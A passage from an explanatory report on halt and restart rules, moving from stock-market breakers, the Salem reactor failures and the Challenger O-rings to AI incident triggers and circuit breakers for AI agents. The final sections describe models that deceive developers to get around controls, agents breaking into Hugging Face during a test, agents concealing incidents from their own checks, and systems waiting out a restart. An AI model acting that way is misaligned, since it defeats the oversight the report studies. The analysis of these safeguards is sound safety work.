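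This argument has some merit, but the sample is tiny. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so traders had almost no time to rush to trade before the halt. On 16 March they had one second. Only on 18 March did the index fall for long before the halt, for about two hours, so the finding of no magnet effect rests largely on that day and on 11 March. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% level, where the market would close for the day and the rush should in theory be strongest.

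### Korea in 2026

South Korea has recently had far more halts than the United States. Its exchange halts the main market, the KOSPI, for 20 minutes when the index has been down at least 8% for one minute, with further thresholds at 15% and 20%, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026). India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026) reports that the halt on 7 July 2026 was the sixth of the year and the twelfth ever, so there had been as many halts in about six months as in all previous years combined. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) lists the halt on 6 November as the tenth of the year, though other outlets reported it as the eleventh.

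The composition of the index is part of the reason. Two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, account for more than half its weight, according to IBTimes Australia's *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*, so doubts about AI spending can halt trading in every other company too. The S&P 500 is much broader. The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* reports that it fell 3.7% on 20 November in a global sell-off of AI shares, little more than half the fall needed to trigger its first halt.

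Korea also has a milder rule, the "sidecar". When futures on the KOSPI's largest shares move by 5% for a full minute, the exchange suspends program trading in that direction for five minutes, while ordinary orders continue. The rule applies to rises as well as falls. Together with a similar rule on the smaller Kosdaq market, it had been triggered 101 times in 2026 by 24 November, according to 홍 (2026), in *벌써 101번째 사이드카 …‘미장’ 외국인 피리 소리에 ‘춤바람’ 난 ‘국장’*. In The Korea Times' *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026), critics argue that traders rush to place orders before the suspension and that more orders build up during it. The United States scrapped its sidecar in 1999.

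Any fall to 8% has to pass 5% first, so the critics' examples of 28 and 29 July, when a sidecar failed to stop the fall and a full halt followed, don't by themselves show a magnet effect. Exchange figures in Asia Today's *올해 서킷·사이드카 총 ‘45회’ 발동…10년 새 최대 폭증* show 12 sidecars on falls in the KOSPI and three full halts by mid-June, so at most a quarter of those sidecars led to a halt. The random model, with σ at 3 points, predicts that about a third of falls that reach 5% would continue to 8%. Twelve cases are too few to rule out a magnet effect, and the two rules measure slightly different things, but the figures give no reason to suspect a strong effect.

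The effect of the full halts is also unclear. On 28 July the KOSPI closed down 10.84%, well below the level at which trading was halted. On 6 November it fell by as much as 8.7%, then recovered to close down 6.0%. The government held an emergency meeting during that day's halt, so the halt itself may have contributed little to the recovery.

The one-minute test in both Korean rules prevents a halt when the index dips for only a few seconds, but it also gives traders watching the index up to a minute's warning. The American rule acts on a single reading, which leaves traders less time to rush in orders before the halt but depends more on that reading being right.

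### A halt inside one firm

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Its technicians had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated old code that kept buying and selling after those orders had been filled. Staff looked for the fault while the servers went on trading, and made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven working servers.

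The market-wide breaker did not trip, because the S&P 500 barely moved. The fault endangered Knight itself, so the measure that mattered was the firm's own position. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.6 billion, or roughly $150 million per minute of the fault. If those positions had grown at an even pace, an automatic limit of $300 million would have stopped the orders in about two minutes.

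An SEC rule already in force required brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before sending them, and to block any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that looked like mistakes. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

A limit of this kind has no magnet effect on faulty software, which isn't programmed to respond to the limit by trading faster. But a human trader who has nearly reached a daily loss limit may take a reckless last gamble to win the money back, or hide a trade in another account.

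### When a threshold changes what people do

A threshold can change people's behaviour if they can see it approaching and would gain by acting before it is reached. Methane in a mine does not react to a limit, but the captains in Hawaii's swordfish fishery could. If the fleet has caught 15 leatherback turtles and the sixteenth will close the fishery, each captain has a reason to fish hard while it is still open, which makes a sixteenth catch more likely.

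Acting before a threshold is reached isn't always harmful, though. A bank's trading desk that nears its limit of exceptions can take smaller risks, and a welder near the yearly dose limit can stand further from the source. Both responses make them less likely to reach the limit, as the rule's designers would want, whereas selling early in a falling market pushes prices closer to the level that triggers a halt. The designer of a threshold therefore has to consider how people will act as they near it, and whether that will make reaching it more or less likely.

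Hiding the trip point would make it harder for investors to rush to sell just before a halt, but they might then sell even earlier for fear of a halt at any moment, and nobody could check that the exchange had applied the rule fairly. It is usually better to reduce the harm to investors who still want to sell when trading stops. Wide gaps between levels, short halts and single-price auctions all do this in part. Hong Kong goes further with its large shares. When the price of one moves too far within five minutes, trading continues for the next five inside a fixed band, so an investor who needs to sell can often still do so, but only at a price within the band.

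## When activity may restart

US exchanges restart share trading 15 minutes after a 7% fall halts it. Their rule depends only on elapsed time, so trading resumes whether or not the news has changed. A US nuclear plant that has shut down after crossing a safety limit stays shut until the NRC judges that the hazard has gone and authorises a restart.

### Five reset rules

| The activity may restart when | Example | What this shows about the hazard |
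|---|---|---|
| A fixed time has passed | A Hawaii swordfish boat that reaches its turtle limit waits five days in port | Nothing, unless the hazard fades with time |
| The count has dropped out of the window | A worker at the yearly dose limit returns when the new year begins | The recent total is lower, but the cause may remain |
| A limited trial has succeeded | A recloser switches a power line back on | The hazard was absent during the trial |
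| Someone has found and corrected the cause | An electrician repairs a short circuit before resetting the breaker | That cause has gone, if the diagnosis was right |
| An outside body has given permission | The NRC authorises a reactor to restart | Someone with less to gain from a restart has reviewed the evidence |

If an activity may restart once old incidents drop out of the window, it can restart with the original fault still present. Suppose a regulator halts a chemical plant after two incidents in a rolling 19 months. A plant that isn't running has no incidents, so its count will return to zero within 19 months even if nobody has repaired the faulty equipment. This isn't a problem for radiation dose limits, because they are meant to cap harm rather than detect a fault.

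The value of an outside body's permission to restart depends on what that body checks. After one reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, the undamaged one stayed shut for six years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then voted 4–1 to let it run, citing "reasonable assurance" that it was safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Approves TMI-1 Restart* (1985). GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a review by Congress's auditors, judged the NRC's restart decisions reasonable but said the agency needed criteria for making them.

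### The software circuit breaker

Software engineers have worked out the trial rule in the most detail. A shop's website may depend on a separate payment service. If that service stops answering, each request ties up part of the website while it waits, and soon the website may fail too. In his book *Release It!* (2007), the engineer Michael Nygard described a circuit breaker for this problem, a small piece of code that sits between the two programs. It is always in one of three states:

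- **Closed:** requests go through, as current does in a closed circuit, and the breaker counts failures. When the count reaches a set number, the breaker opens.
- **Open:** the breaker rejects every request immediately, without contacting the service. After a set wait, it becomes half-open.
- **Half-open:** the breaker lets a trial request through. If the trial succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again and the wait restarts.

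The code in Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* makes one trial call at a time. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes a version that lets a limited number of requests through and reopens if any of them fails.

By default, the software library Infuse opens a breaker after five failures and waits 60 seconds before each trial request. Suppose a payment service breaks down at 12:00:00 and recovers at 12:02:30, the website sends one request a second, and a failed request takes one second to fail. The fifth failure comes at 12:00:05 and opens the breaker. Trial requests at 12:01:05 and 12:02:06 both fail. The next one, at 12:03:07, succeeds and closes the breaker, but for the 37 seconds since the service recovered, the breaker has turned away customers whose payments would have gone through.

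A ten-second wait would have cut that delay to eight seconds, but the breaker would have sent 13 failed trials instead of two. One extra request does little harm, but thousands of websites retrying every ten seconds can keep a struggling service from recovering.

A successful trial is also weak evidence that a service has recovered. A service that fails half its requests will pass a single trial half the time, though it would pass five in a row only 3% of the time. A service that can handle five requests may still collapse when all customers return at once.

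### Reset gaps and lengthening waits

If an activity may restart at the same level that stopped it, it can switch on and off repeatedly. In the tank from the section on industrial safety systems, the feed valve shuts at 10 bar. Suppose it could reopen as soon as the reading fell below 10 bar. If the instrument's reading varied by 0.2 bar either way and reopening the valve briefly raised the pressure by 1 bar, the valve would shut again almost at once, and each cycle would wear it further.

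The reset level should therefore be below the trip point by more than the noise and the rebound combined. Here the true pressure could be 0.2 bar above the reading at the reset, and the next reading could be 0.2 bar too high, so the gap should be more than 1.4 bar and the reset level below 8.6 bar. Engineers call this gap hysteresis. A wider gap prevents more false restarts but keeps the plant idle for longer. The American coal-mine rule has no gap, since work stops at 1.0% methane and may resume below 1.0%. That is less of a problem when a person decides and can wait to see whether the level is still falling.

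Repeated trips are a reason to wait longer before each reset. If a breaker trips again right after a reset, either the last wait was too short or waiting doesn't help. Microsoft, quoted in chipx86's programming notes, advises waiting a few seconds at first, then a few minutes if the fault persists.

One common method is to double the wait after each failed trial. In the payment example, waits of 10, 20, 40 and 80 seconds would have led to only three failed trials and a delay of eight seconds. The delay would have been that short partly by luck, because doubling can keep a service off after it recovers for about as long as the breaker had already been open. That extra wait matters little after a ten-second fault but a lot after a day-long one. A power line's recloser stops trying after a few attempts and locks out.

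### Salem, February 1983

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, staff restarted a reactor after correcting the faults they had found, without realising that its automatic shutdown had failed. The power that held up the control rods passed through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods and stop the reactor. Each breaker had an undervoltage attachment that opened it when the attachment lost power, and a shunt coil that opened it when the coil received power. The automatic shutdown signal went only to the undervoltage attachments, while the operators' hand switch triggered both mechanisms.

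Two breakers had already failed at the plant's other reactor, Unit 2. One failed a test in August 1982, and the other did not open in a real trip on 6 January 1983. In NRC's *Discussion and Possible Vote on Restart of Salem Units 1 and 2* (1983), an unofficial transcript, Commissioner Victor Gilinsky complained that each time staff replaced the breaker and returned the reactor to service before they knew why it had failed. Technicians then serviced breakers at Unit 1. Dircks's *Salem Restart Evaluation* (1983), the NRC staff's report to the commissioners, found that the paperwork had wrongly classed this work as unrelated to safety, so quality inspectors did not review it.

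On 22 February, Unit 1 was starting up and had reached 20% power when it lost one of its electrical supplies. The crew lost control of the water supply to the steam generators, and the water level fell until the protection system signalled for a trip, but both breakers stayed closed. The control room supervisor ordered a manual trip at about the same moment. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back, but the manual trip came only about three seconds after the automatic signal.

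The crew were busy with other alarms and did not notice that the automatic trip had failed. The plant's computer had printed the time of each event, but the staff who reviewed the shutdown checked only the order. The automatic signal came first on the printout, so they concluded that it had stopped the reactor. They concentrated on the electrical and water problems. On the afternoon of 23 February, the assistant general manager approved a restart.

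The reactor ran with a broken automatic trip until 25 February. That day, at 12% power, the water level fell again and both breakers failed again. The operators stopped the reactor by hand about 25 seconds later. They had checked other instruments before acting, partly because faults in neighbouring alarm panels had made them doubt the relevant one. They took about half an hour to realise that the protection system had failed.

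The same day, the NRC issued *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), which stated that it "cannot be ascertained" whether the manual or the automatic trip had stopped the reactor on 22 February. On 26 February, after questions from the NRC, the company reread the printout and determined from the timings which trip had stopped the reactor.

Nobody was hurt, and the low power made both failures less dangerous. The NRC calculated that if the reactor had lost all its feedwater at full power, the operators would have had about a minute and a half to shut it down before the pressure put valves needed for emergency cooling at risk. A later NRC analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, estimated a 2.3 in 1,000 chance that each event would have led to core damage.

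The NRC told Senator Joseph Biden in June of that year that the restart had been "not adequately nor properly justified", and it proposed a fine of $850,000. The staff at Salem had checked only why the reactor needed to stop, not whether the equipment meant to stop it had worked. They believed they were following a sound reset rule because they had found and corrected real faults.

### The post-trip review

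In July 1983 the NRC sent every operating nuclear plant *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (Generic Letter 83-28). Its requirements included a post-trip review to make sure that, before restarting after an unplanned shutdown, staff fully understood the cause and how the safety equipment had responded. Plants had 120 days to report, under oath, how far they met the requirements.

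NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* sets out what it expected of the review. Before a restart, the review team should have:

- established the root cause and the sequence of events
- corrected the cause in the near term
- confirmed that the major safety systems responded within their limits
- found no new safety concern, such as a fault that occurs much more often than expected.

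A senior manager with experience of running the reactor and an engineer trained to analyse such events must both agree to the restart. If either refuses, or if the team can't meet one of the criteria, the case goes to a review committee. The plant must also preserve the physical evidence.

A review of this kind would probably have caught the failure of 22 February, because checking the safety systems' response means comparing the time of the signal with the time the breakers opened. But the guidelines do not strictly require a known cause before restart. At Salem, the general manager could still approve a restart after an unexplained trip, once the committee had investigated and made its recommendation. The committee's members were independent of the first review, but they worked for the company, which was losing money while the reactor was shut down.

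### When nobody is sure of the cause

Investigators never established exactly why the Salem breakers failed. The NRC staff mainly blamed wear, made worse by too little lubrication and poor maintenance, but dirt and frequent use may also have contributed. Somebody apparently lubricated the failed parts soon after the second event, and they then worked every time. Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, told the commissioners he doubted that anyone would ever know the cause for certain.

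The company fitted new undervoltage attachments, which passed 25 tests at the manufacturer and ten more at the plant. By the rule of three, 35 successes show only that such a part fails less than about 9% of the time. The NRC staff had been assuming that a whole trip system would fail about 3 times in 100,000. Showing that by experience would take about 100,000 successful trips, or 10,000 years at the ten trips a year the NRC assumed for a typical reactor. No trial can be long enough, so most restarts after a rare, serious failure have to be based on knowledge of the cause.

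If the cause of a failure remains uncertain, adding a second way to stop the activity can partly make up for not knowing it. The NRC required plants with this kind of breaker to connect the automatic trip signal to the shunt coil as well as the undervoltage attachment. If the attachment then stuck, whether from dirt or wear, it could no longer prevent an automatic trip by itself. The coil does not help if the breaker itself jams, so the company also had to test both mechanisms and the hand switches within the 24 hours before each start-up.

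Gilinsky thought this missed the point. "This is not just a breaker failure. This is an organization failure," he told his colleagues. The NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, put more weight on whether the new breakers worked. The company had checked about 15,670 maintenance orders marked as unrelated to safety and found only 35 misclassified under its rules at the time, which suggests that the breaker paperwork was not typical. But replacing the breakers would not make staff read the next printout more carefully, so Gilinsky was right that the restart should also depend on how the company reviewed its own failures. The other commissioners were satisfied that the company had changed enough and allowed the restart. Gilinsky still disagreed in June, and said the staff reports had left out some of management's most important violations.

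### A ten-day pause and a two-year shutdown

A restart can be justified even if the hazard remains. On 13 April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six women among nearly 7 million recipients developed a rare combination of blood clots and low platelets, the cells that help blood to clot.

By 23 April the agencies had confirmed 15 cases of clotting among about 8 million recipients. All 15 patients were women, 13 of them under 50, and three had died. An expert committee estimated that every million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would cause about seven cases of clotting but prevent about 300 hospital admissions and six deaths from Covid-19. The same number of doses given to older women would cause about one case of clotting and prevent some 2,500 admissions. The committee voted 10–4 to resume vaccination, and the agencies lifted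 the pause that day and added a warning.

The vaccine had not changed, so the clotting risk remained. But the pause had given doctors time to report cases, learn to recognise them, and find out that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make this condition worse. Resuming was harder to justify for younger women, because most could choose another vaccine without this risk. As more cases were reported, the agencies advised people in December 2021 to prefer other vaccines, and in May 2022 they restricted this one to a narrow group.

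At the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, the company could remove the hazard. In March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the pressure.

The company replaced the lid with one from an unfinished plant in Michigan. The hole followed years in which acid deposits built up and managers put off cleaning and inspecting the lid, so a new lid was not enough and the NRC placed the plant under special oversight. In such cases, according to an NRC manual, the head of the regional office sets up an oversight panel and must judge whether the company's programme of corrections is acceptable. While the reactor was shut, the company also found faults elsewhere, including emergency pumps that debris could have damaged.

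The NRC allowed the restart in March 2004, two years after the discovery, and required independent assessments every year for five years. During inspections in 2010, workers found cracks in metal tubes that pass through the replacement lid. Like the old tubes, these were made of an alloy prone to this kind of cracking. The company had corrected the damage and the neglect but had not removed the original weakness. This time, workers found the cracks before the acid had done comparable harm.

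### Does the count return to zero?

In Microsoft's software breaker, a successful trial sets the failure count back to zero. That makes sense for a network connection, where five failures in the morning are weak evidence that it will fail in the afternoon. Some software also lets staff clear the failure record by hand. SmallRye's *Circuit Breaker* describes a command that returns every breaker in an application to its initial state.

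Whether an incident count should return to zero depends on why it was kept. If the count measures harm, such as radiation doses or turtles caught by a fishery, a repair is no reason to reset it, because the harm has already happened. If the count is evidence of a fault, incidents whose cause has been corrected can reasonably be removed, but the others should stay. The operator will want to attribute as many incidents as possible to the corrected cause, so someone else should check those attributions.

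A partial reset is a compromise between returning the count to zero and keeping it in full. In the chemical plant's CUSUM test, an incident adds 2.30 to the score, a quiet month subtracts 0.09 and the limit is 2.89. If the score restarts at half the limit, about 1.45, rather than zero, a single incident in the first nine months will stop the plant again. After that, the plant is allowed the same tolerance as any other plant. This probation seems fairer than wiping the record or holding old incidents against the plant indefinitely.

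### Who may lift the halt

An operator losing money during a shutdown has a reason to accept the first plausible explanation of the incident. But the operator also knows the equipment best and can act fastest. Requiring approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after every routine reactor trip would keep many sound plants idle and leave its inspectors less time for serious cases.

Regulators' own motives can affect when they halt an activity or let it restart. In late 2001 the NRC's staff drafted an order that would have shut the Davis-Besse nuclear plant for inspection by the end of the year, but they let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the staff had made this decision largely to reduce the cost to the company. A regulator can also be too slow to allow a restart, because the public will blame it for an accident afterward but seldom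 for months of unnecessary delay.

It is probably best to let the operator restart without outside permission only when the cause is clear and the safety equipment has worked. Under that rule, Salem's managers would have needed permission on 23 February, but only if someone had noticed that the breakers had failed. Whether an outsider hears of the problem depends on the operator's own review, so inspectors also need to check a sample of the restarts that looked routine.

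People outside the industry can also try to intervene. In April 1983 New Jersey's Public Advocate asked the NRC to delay the Salem restart until the company had taken further steps, but the NRC refused. Residents near a reactor bear much of the risk of an early restart, so they have a strong claim to see the evidence, even if they have no veto.

### When harmless trips raise the limit

If an activity keeps tripping its limit and nothing bad follows, people begin to see the limit as too strict. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one form of this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the January 1986 space shuttle disaster, which killed all seven crew members.

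Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would never damage them. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring. They calculated that enough rubber remained to seal the joint and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Later flights had worse damage, and the engineers accepted that as well. In 1985, after gas had burned right through one ring, managers formally barred further launches until someone solved the problem, but then waived the bar for every flight, including Challenger's last.

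Vaughan argued that the people involved mostly followed the rules and had a technical justification for each step. She found this more worrying than the common view that managers had knowingly gambled to keep to a schedule. They used each decision as the baseline for the next, so nobody had to approve the full change from no damage to severe damage at once.

The Challenger disaster happened on the 25th shuttle flight. The 24 safe flights before it showed only, by the rule of three, that the chance of disaster was below about one in eight per flight. So the safe returns were very weak evidence that the damage was acceptable, though each one probably felt like confirmation.

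Sometimes a limit is too strict and should be raised, as when American exchanges raised their trading thresholds in 1998. Raising a limit is justified if the people doing it have learned something about the hazard, but not if they have only noticed that nothing has gone wrong yet. One safeguard is to count every waiver as an incident. With a limit of two waivers, the shuttle could not have flown under a third without a decision from someone outside the programme.

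### When a quick restart is safer

Keeping an activity halted during a long investigation can do more harm than the hazard itself. South Africa and the United States both paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in April 2021. South Africa's pause lasted about two weeks, when it was using no other vaccine. The pause did much less harm in the United States, where most people could get a different vaccine the same week.

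Another day of investigation is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an accident by more than *h*/*M*, where *h* is the cost of a day's halt and *M* is the cost of the accident. If a halt costs $1 million a day and an accident would cost $1 billion, the day has to reduce the chance by more than one in a thousand. The first days of an investigation usually meet this standard, because investigators start with the most likely causes, but days in the third month may not. Comparing the timings on Salem's printout would easily have met it, because the comparison needed so little extra time.

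Quick restarts work best where most faults clear by themselves and a failed attempt does little damage. Both are usually true of overhead power lines, where a recloser can restore power to a hospital within seconds. Stock exchanges also restart quickly, with an auction, because investors who can't sell may be unable to pay their debts. After a reactor trip, other power stations can usually make up the lost electricity while staff spend another day finding out what happened.

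## Incident triggers for AI systems and the legal power to stop them

The NRC could keep a reactor at Salem shut because nobody may run a reactor in the United States without an NRC licence. No American agency licenses AI models, so after an incident it is often unclear who may order a halt, and on what evidence. Companies and researchers have proposed capability triggers, which are set off by evidence that a model could do something dangerous, and incident triggers, which are set off by something that has already happened.

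### Dangerous capabilities as a trigger

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Karnofsky (2024) describes capability triggers as "if-then commitments". A developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay development or release if they are not. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire, although a test result, rather than an event in the world, triggers the rule.

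He suggests six such capabilities. They include guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, and automating AI research. Of the other four, two concern cyberattacks, one concerns state weapons programmes and one concerns mass persuasion. To qualify, a capability had to carry a real chance of damage above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of damage above $10 billion. It also had to need safeguards that are difficult to put in place, because developers can adopt easy ones straight away.

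Nobody can safely test whether a model helps amateurs build real weapons, so Karnofsky proposes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that developers could run. For example, the model might guide an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as making the weapon. Limit evals are expensive, so developers would start with cheaper tests that any model able to pass the limit eval should also pass. A model that fails these probably lacks the capability. If a model passes the limit eval, it might still lack the capability, but the developer has no better test and should act as if the capability is there.

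By December 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies along these lines, and 16 companies had said they would write one. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the version in force since July, Anthropic promises to delay "as needed" in two of three scenarios about competitors, according to Perez. OpenAI still promises to "halt further development" at its highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 it could not rule out that a model had reached that level. It paused the internal work that lacked stronger security but kept developing the model. Google DeepMind's policy provides only for withholding a release. None of the three policies explains how to stop a model that people are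 already using.

There is a reasonable argument for Anthropic's change. If one developer stops while equally capable rivals carry on, the dangerous capability arrives anyway, and the developer that stopped has less influence over what happens next. But a pledge that lapses when rivals are close behind doesn't bind the developer when the pressure to carry on is greatest. It is also harder to check, because outsiders can't measure a "significant lead" as easily as a test score.

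### What counts as an incident

Most legal definitions of an AI incident require confirmed harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that all four kinds of "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, counts the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only if it leads to harm such as death or injury.

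A developer may notice within hours that a model has been stolen but never learn what the thieves did with it. Whoever investigates the resulting harm may not know that a stolen model was involved. In that case, neither alone has enough evidence to show that the incident meets the legal definition.

The one exception in SB 53 is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which can count as a critical safety incident before it has harmed anyone. The deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and must happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

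Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a much wider definition of an incident. Before releasing an advanced system, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Broad claims in the case would rest on narrower ones. For example, the claim that the model is not a serious cyber threat might rest on the claim that it can't help a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit software flaws in realistic conditions. Any event that weakens a claim would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

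If such a person broke into a practice network with the model's help, the developer would have to report it even though nobody had lost anything. Ortega based the scheme on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous germs, which already cover some near misses. The agency could coordinate an emergency containment, investigate the cause and require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

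Ortega's definition of an incident is broad, because almost any bad news weakens a claim a little. Suppose a developer is 98% sure of a claim, which is odds of 49 to 1. An event that is twice as likely if the claim is false cuts the odds to 24.5 to 1, or 96%. An event that is ten times as likely cuts them to 4.9 to 1, or 83%. Both events are incidents under the definition, but only the second seems worth an urgent call to the government. The agency would probably need to set a cut-off and also read the claims before release, because a developer can protect itself by writing vague ones.

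The scheme covers only systems released to the public, so it would not have covered OpenAI's agents when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026. Ortega notes that developers could write the same kind of case for internal use.

A wide definition makes sense for reporting, where a false alarm creates some paperwork. It would be a poor rule for halting a service that millions of people use, and Ortega leaves containment to the agency's judgement. It is probably better to record a wide range of incidents and halt services for a much shorter list of them.

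### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues wrote a set of escalation rules and then tried them on ten documented incidents. The rules sort incidents into three groups: those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that call for sharing information or offering support ("alert"), and those that need no international response ("discard"). They work as an alarm, since escalating an incident doesn't stop anything. An assessor goes through eight criteria in order:

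1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does existing law exclude it, as it may for military uses?
3. Is it a kind that always needs escalation, such as help with a biological weapon, stolen weights or a developer's loss of control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that all of them should count together?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was the harm on a scale of one to five?
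6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

An incident escalates if it meets the third criterion, or if it reaches level 4 for severity and has spread across borders. Five of the ten incidents escalated, including a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent. Two led to alerts, and three were discarded, including an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. When the suspected weapon could kill many people, first requiring proof that AI was involved can delay a response as much as waiting for proof of harm.

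Through the exercise, the researchers identified four design patterns that cause under-detection, including requiring confirmed harm and judging each incident alone. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images of people per hour without their consent. One image might rate level 2 or 3, but the researchers rated all the images together at level 4 or 5. EU rules already require banks to add up computer failures that share a root cause, but neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has an equivalent.

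Thresholds can also be impossible to apply. Before a developer can report an "infringement" of laws protecting fundamental rights, someone has to list those laws and work out how a breach of each would appear in the developer's data. SB 53's thresholds are easy to apply but very high: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A data breach that caused psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below both.

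The remaining pattern is a trigger that depends on separate events when the harm is continuous. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This harm has no beginning and no single incident to report, so a trigger would either be on permanently or leave it out.

For such cases, the researchers propose acting on an abnormal change in the rate. With 500,000 cases a week, chance alone would usually move the total by no more than about 1,400 either way, so even a 1% rise would stand out. But a small change in how OpenAI classifies conversations could produce the same rise. A trigger based only on change would also allow harm to continue at its starting level, however high, so it needs a fixed ceiling as well. The researchers allow for a ceiling, but say companies must first agree on what to count.

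Ten incidents are a small sample, and the people who wrote the rules also applied them. Nobody had independently decided which incidents should escalate, so the exercise can reveal gaps but can't give an error rate. Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category of the written severity scale, yet both escalated on severity once the assessors grouped the cases. Those two results seem to have depended more on the assessors' judgement than on the scale.

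### Circuit breakers for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by running code or using a web browser. It can do damage long before a report reaches a regulator, so several researchers have proposed breakers that act inside or around the agent. Of the three designs described here, only AIR has been tested in an experiment.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes rules with three parts: a trigger tied to a particular tool, a check for an incident defined in ordinary words, and a remedy. In one example, each time the agent runs Python code, it checks whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, it deletes the copy, makes sure that no other sensitive file is exposed, and abandons the task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans. A single incident is enough to cause a halt, but the halt covers only that task, and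 the agent can start the next one immediately.

The researchers tested three agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5. One writes code, one does chores in a simulated home and one uses a browser. The researchers gave the agents 1,210 risky tasks from existing collections. The agents refused or failed many, which left 757 incidents.

| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Recurrence blocked |
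|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 that could be repaired | 535 |
| Household | 250 | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

AIR detected 96% of the incidents, but it checks only after each step, when the damage may already be done. The researchers treated 445 of the code agent's 567 incidents, such as posting a sensitive file online, as impossible to undo. In those cases the breaker could only make a repeat less likely.

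The breaker had no false trips in 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks. By the rule of three, that shows only that the false-trip rate is below about 3.5%. The browser agent completed only eight of its 35 tasks, so many of them barely tested the breaker. These trials did not include the code agent, which had caused most of the incidents. The checks made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

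The test conditions favoured AIR because Xiao and colleagues wrote its rules from the same lists of risks they used to test it. When GPT-5 wrote the rules from a few examples, detection fell from 96% to 85% for code, from 94% to 89% for the browser and from 100% to 96% for household tasks. A company using AIR would also meet incidents nobody had listed.

A deeper weakness is that the same model that caused the incident decides whether there was one and carries out the repair. That may be good enough for an agent that makes honest mistakes, but it offers little protection against one that is concealing something. Xiao and colleagues suggest sending cases to a person when the agent reports low confidence, but this also relies on the agent's own report.

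*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes that the system be disconnected by default if the breaker itself is compromised. A shutdown valve that closes when it loses power follows the same principle. The drawback is that anyone who can damage the breaker can also shut down the service, which would be serious if a hospital depended on it. Gruetzemacher considers breakers generally unsuitable for cutting off power or other critical infrastructure on a wide scale, because a false trip could be catastrophic.

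He would use breakers mainly for accidents, such as many agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow. Breaking the connection stops such an accident, and the systems can then restart in a limited "safe mode" while engineers look for faults. An AI system that is working against people might wait for the restart, so he would keep it halted until someone had verified that the threat was gone. In the first hours of an incident, though, the people in charge may not know whether they are facing an accident or a system working against them.

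*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, considers future markets in which large numbers of agents trade with each other. Its circuit breakers would monitor for signs such as a jump in transactions or one group of agents taking over the computing resources. The response would be tiered. At the lowest tier, the market would throttle particular agents by charging them more or limiting how many requests they could make. At the highest, it would pause all non-essential activity. Full operation could resume once someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

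That reset rule is weaker than the post-trip review at nuclear plants, because people can categorize an anomaly without knowing what caused it. The proposal also doesn't say how large a jump should trip the breaker. Trading agents might learn to rush their orders through before a pause, as investors may do before a trading halt. Tomašev and colleagues would keep details of the monitoring secret from the agents to prevent this, but that secrecy has the same drawback as hiding a trip point from investors.

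### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

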